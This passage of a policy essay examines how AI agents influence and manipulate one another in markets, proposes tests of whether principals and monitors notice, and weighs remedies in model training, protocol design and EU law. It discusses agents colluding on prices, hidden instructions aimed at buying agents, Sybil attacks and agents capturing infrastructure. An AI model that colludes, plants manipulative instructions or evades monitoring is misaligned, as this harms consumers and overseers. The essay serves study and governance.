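A good test would measure how much agents influence one another and how often their principals notice. Suppose 200 people each have an agent that chooses an office supplier after talking to other agents. For 100 of them, the other agents include a minority that always recommends supplier B, although B is more expensive. For the other 100, the setup is the same but without that minority. If 50% of the agents in the first set choose B and 20% in the second do, the minority's influence is 30 percentage points.

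Before learning whether their agent was manipulated, all 200 principals would say whether they think something improper influenced it. If 45 of the 100 principals with manipulated agents say yes, but so do 40 of the 100 with untouched agents, the principals can hardly tell the difference. Without the untouched group, researchers would mistake general distrust of agents for successful detection.

The researchers should vary what the principals can see. Some would receive only the final choice, others the full conversation, and others a report from a monitoring model. The agents would answer the same question separately, to show whether they had noticed something without reporting it. Timing also matters, because a warning may come too late once a group has accepted a bad example. As Vaid's reviewer showed, the researchers would also have to measure whether detection changes what the agents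 do.

To separate intended manipulation from unintended influence, researchers could give the minority the same messages in two versions of the test. In one, its agents would be instructed to promote B, while in the other they would prefer B but have no instructions to persuade anyone. If monitors caught only the first version, they would be detecting the plan to persuade but missing the influence. Afterwards, the researchers would explain to every principal what had happened and ask whether they would have rejected it. Some might not mind, particularly sellers who had profited from high prices.

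The test should also include much larger groups. A person can read everything four agents write to one another, but in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. At that scale, principals would depend on monitoring models, which may share the weaknesses of the agents they watch.

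## Does the remedy belong in the model, the protocol or the law?

A principal who can't read 70,000 messages depends on precautions other people took before the agents started talking. The three views disagree about who those people should be. If the risks come from individual models, developers should train the models differently. If they come from interaction, the designers of protocols and marketplaces should change how agents meet. If they come from ownership, legislators and courts should limit what owners may do. But a remedy that works is only weak evidence for the matching view, because a change to a marketplace can also offset a fault in a model.

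### Training models to hold firm

A developer can show a model conversations in which several agents repeat a wrong answer, and reward it for keeping the right answer. Similar training with misleading arguments can make the model harder to persuade. The results so far depend heavily on the model. Training against persuasion worked well for GPT-4o-mini but not for the Llama models.

The cost is that the model may also reject good advice. The strongest prompting method in Hussain and Nielbo's tests gives an idea of the trade-off, with 7.9 percentage points more correct answers kept and 15.3 points fewer corrections accepted. Suppose the agent is right and its peers are wrong in a share q of their disagreements, and the reverse is true in the rest. The method then changes the share of correct final answers by

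7.9q − 15.3(1 − q)

percentage points, which is a gain only if q is above about 0.66. An agent surrounded by weaker agents would benefit, while one that consults specialists would do worse. The developer can't know which case applies, because its customers choose the agent's company.

Such training can also fail to address the problem. In the naming game, an agent that had failed with both letters tended to go back to M, although nobody had told it anything false. And if every agent in a group starts with the same prejudice, training them all to be firmer preserves it.

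### Limiting what agents tell one another

Designers can also change which messages each agent sees without changing the models. Removing links between agents weakens the majority's influence, but it makes one planted answer harder to outvote. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, lists some milder options. In a blind vote, every agent answers before it sees the others' answers. The system can also vary which agent speaks first, and drop old messages, because false agreement tends to build up over many rounds.

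Another option is for agents to pass information in a form instead of free text. An agent that passes on an insurance claim would fill in the policy number, the date and the amount, and the next agent could see at once if a field was empty. A form leaves little room for a persuasive paragraph or a hidden instruction. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. That suggests poor coordination is a common problem, but it does not show how many of those failures a form would have prevented.

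Forms also lose information, such as a customer's request that the driver knock loudly because she is hard of hearing. They don't stop bias that can be recorded in a field. In the welfare state that Darius and colleagues imagine, the "high risk" label would pass from office to office on a form just as easily as in a letter. Two companies may also read the same field differently, for example if one takes "deadline" to mean the dispatch date and the other takes it to mean the delivery date.

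### Mixing models

Agents should catch more of one another's mistakes if they run on models that make different mistakes, but different models often make the same ones. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. A designer who treats agreement between two models as independent confirmation will therefore be too confident.

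Using different models in a group weakened biased consensus in Okawa's debates but did not generally reduce collusion in Lee's markets. It also costs money, since a company has to buy, test and update several models. If the company adds a weaker model for the sake of variety, the group may perform worse.

### Random order and verified identities

Releasing all offers together in random order removes the fastest seller's advantage without changing the buyers' models. The buyer waits slightly longer, and the marketplace loses a ranking that may have put suitable sellers first. The marketplace could avoid most of that loss by shuffling only the sellers that meet all the buyer's requirements. But agents would still favour famous brands and well-written descriptions.

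A seller can also cheat a lottery by entering it more than once. If one of ten equal sellers registers nine extra agents under false names, it has ten of the 19 places and an expected 53% of the sales. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. The same method can create a false reputation, for example by having invented customers praise an invented shop.

Verified identities tie each agent to a person or company, so a marketplace can give each seller one place, however many agents it runs. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. This shows how easy it is to create extra identities, though many of those agents may have had no dishonest purpose.

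Identity checks don't help when many independent agents share a bias, or when an attacker takes over an honest seller's agent. They also reduce privacy and give marketplaces a way to keep out competitors' agents. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents across the open internet the way the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues free certificates to websites. Cancelling an identity is difficult too, because everyone who might rely on it has to be told.

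### Testing agents together

Testing agents together before release could show which of these measures a system needs. For example, several companies could let their agents trade with play money in a shared test market for a few weeks and compare the results. This is the most direct way to address the worry that agents could pass every individual test and still do harm as a group.

Testing a population of agents also takes a lot of computing. Twenty agents with only two possible states each have more than a million combinations of states, and the same starting point can lead to different results. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs without one. With a thousand agents in each run, that means running 300,000 agents to test one version of one market. For simple tasks, forecasting the population's behavior from a single model's responses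 would take much less computing.

Test results can also go out of date quickly. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test against a handful of competitors but six months later faces dozens, whose strategies have changed. A company that doesn't know which agents its own will encounter has to invent them for the test, perhaps from copies of its own agent, and may leave out the kind that causes trouble.

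### What a company loses as its agents go further afield

Which of these remedies a company can use depends on whose agents its own agents deal with. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the rules that bind all the agents in them.

| Setting | Who governs the agents | What a company can no longer do alone |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The company governs all of them | Nothing in principle, since it can inspect, change or stop every agent |
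| Several organisations with agreed rules | Each governs its own agents, and the shared rules bind everyone | See the others' models, instructions and logs; test the whole system; reverse a deal |
| Open environment | Nobody governs them all | Rely on shared rules, or on anyone with the power to require identities, tests or a shutdown |

Within one organisation, the main dangers are mistakes that pass from agent to agent and false agreement between copies of a model. The company can change the models or add a blind vote in an afternoon. When several organisations are involved, their interests differ, so deceptive bargaining and collusion become possible. Mistakes also become harder to undo. In one example, a company lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the new one. A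 manager could cancel the order if it were internal, but to undo an order with an outside supplier, the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

In an open environment, a company can't tell whether the agents it deals with run on the same model as its own. It can still give its agents narrow tasks, cap their spending and treat every incoming message as untrusted. These measures protect the company but do little for the rest of the market.

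Power asymmetries in this last setting can be self-reinforcing, which makes them the most worrying kind, but they are also the least documented. Agents might fill the directories that other agents rely on, take control of a rating system, or use their profits to buy more computing power and earn still more. Reid and colleagues say that agents shaping or capturing their own infrastructure "have not yet been observed at scale". As an early sign, they cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute that found evidence of AI authorship in 6% of MCP servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later. But coding agents presumably write most of this software because a person asked them to, so the increase is weak evidence that agents are taking control of anything.

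### A legal definition that looks at the model

The law might be able to act where no company can act alone. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely along the chain from developers to users. "High-impact" means the capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Recital 111, an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

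In finance, systemic risks arise from the links between banks. The Act instead defines systemic risk by what a model can do, which comes close to treating the risks as belonging to single models.

This leaves a gap when compliant models together cause harm. Suppose four shops use pricing agents from four developers, and prices rise as they did in Lee's experiment. Every developer may have documented and tested its model properly. Lee's agents also ran on their companies' cheapest models, so the price rise was not specific to the most advanced capabilities. A similar rise would probably fall outside the definition, however many customers overpaid. No developer would have a duty to assess the market as a whole, and the shops and the marketplace don't develop general-purpose models.

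The Act's other rules depend on how people use an AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential public services among the high-risk uses. These rules would cover the imagined welfare offices but not ordinary haggling over a washing machine.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers of the most capable models can follow a code to show that they meet their duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following this voluntary code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Its safety chapter for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

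It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of "human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A hotel's hidden sentence that misleads a booking agent doesn't clearly fit, because the sentence acts on software. If it led millions of travellers to the wrong hotels, a regulator could argue that the manipulation reached people through their agents. Unplanned influence, such as copies of one model all praising the same hotel, would be harder to call strategic.

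The Code of Practice deals with interaction more directly. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes discriminatory bias, "colluding" with other AI systems, conflict or poor coordination with them, and interactions between systems in general. Its examples of risks that developers should consider include concentration of power and threats to non-discrimination. Developers must also test the model in the way they expect people to use it, including with its tools and surrounding software. A developer that sells a multi-agent mode would therefore probably have to test it. But developers only have to consider uses they plan or know about, and they still assess their own model rather than the population it joins.

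Developers who sign also promise to report serious incidents and describe the chain of events. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a breach of fundamental rights obligations within 15. If agents from several developers jointly caused an accident, the regulator could combine their reports. But an overcharge of two dollars on each of a million purchases might never count as an incident.

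### Which duties apply now

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Enforcement of the Act's bans, including the ban on AI systems that manipulate people, began the same day, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

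The high-risk rules come later. In June, the Council gave final approval to an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The law postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

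The regulator is small for the task. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By late November, however, the Commission was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

How far the Act covers agents is less certain. *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a note by the law firm ECIJA, reports that the Commission updated its official guidance to confirm that agents can count as AI systems, although the Act never defines "agent". That guidance, the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, points developers to the passages of the code on autonomy, tools and interaction with other systems, but describes the Commission's considerations as "only preliminary at this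 stage". Bertuzzi's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had earlier warned that the Act's definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions.

Since August, the EU AI Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are talking to AI. The rule doesn't cover agents that talk only to other machines, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*. Two shopping agents can therefore settle a price without having to disclose what they are, unless another rule applies.

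### Discrimination, consumer and competition law

Older laws may cover more cases, because they apply to what a company does, whether or not it uses AI. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. The victim doesn't have to prove intent. A bank that rejects applicants because of biased agents would be responsible for its decisions even if no single agent caused the bias.

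Victims still need enough facts to raise a suspicion, which is hard when each person sees only one decision. Data protection law can help with labels that pass between organisations. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. A person can then challenge the score with the organisation that calculated it. None of this helps a seller that agents avoid for no reason, such as the second-best-known hotel chain, because how well known a company is isn't a protected characteristic.

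Consumer law is the closest match for covert manipulation. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading claims that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, and it bans fake reviews. Marketplaces must also explain the main factors behind their rankings. But the average consumer is a person, so if a seller hides an instruction that only software reads, a court would have to decide whether misleading a buyer's agent counts as misleading the buyer. It probably should count, because otherwise a seller could escape the rule by lying to the agent instead. Consumer law offers less protection against a stronger bargainer, since a poor price is not in itself illegal.

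Under competition law, companies collude when they make an agreement or when contact between them replaces independent decisions. Companies may watch their competitors' prices and respond on their own, which is all that Lee's agents did. The distinction is less clear when agents share a platform. In the Eturas case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on online discounts. The Court of Justice held that a court could presume an agency had colluded if it knew of the message and didn't distance itself from it. It is an open question whether a company knows of such a message if only its AI agent has read it.

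Competition law is stronger against a dominant marketplace that favours itself. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for ranking its own shopping service higher in search results. A dominant agent directory that listed its owner's agents first would risk a similar penalty. But an advantage that comes only from a better model is usually lawful, so competition law is much weaker against inequality between agents.

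### The case against new rules

New rules would regulate coordination between agents, which hardly exists yet. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026, they found that organisations rarely tried to make agents coordinate, and that some systems with several agents had only one active at a time. Most of the evidence of harm comes from simulations, often with old models, and a rule based on that evidence could backfire. For example, Lee's results suggest that if a regulator had required competing sellers to use different models, prices in some markets would have gone up.

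Rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Suppose a compulsory group test costs €50,000 per release. That is five cents per customer for a developer with a million customers, but €50 per customer for one with a thousand. A safety rule could then widen the power asymmetry it was meant to reduce. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the recent changes "more cosmetic than real". The Omnibus does simplify duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, and the code lets small developers submit less detailed reports.

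Delaying a remedy also has risks. Reid and colleagues argue that shared identity systems and market-wide monitoring are cheaper to build while agent markets are still forming, and may be impossible to add later. Companies that hold back voluntarily can lose business to those that don't, and collusion usually benefits the companies whose agents collude, so companies are unlikely to fix either problem on their own.

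Companies have little reason to publish embarrassing failures, so better field evidence may not appear by itself. This makes a duty to keep and share records easier to defend than a rule about how to design agents. If the duty applied only to large marketplaces, which already log most of their transactions, small developers would pay almost nothing. Regulators could then check whether weaker agents pay more, month after month, before deciding what to do.
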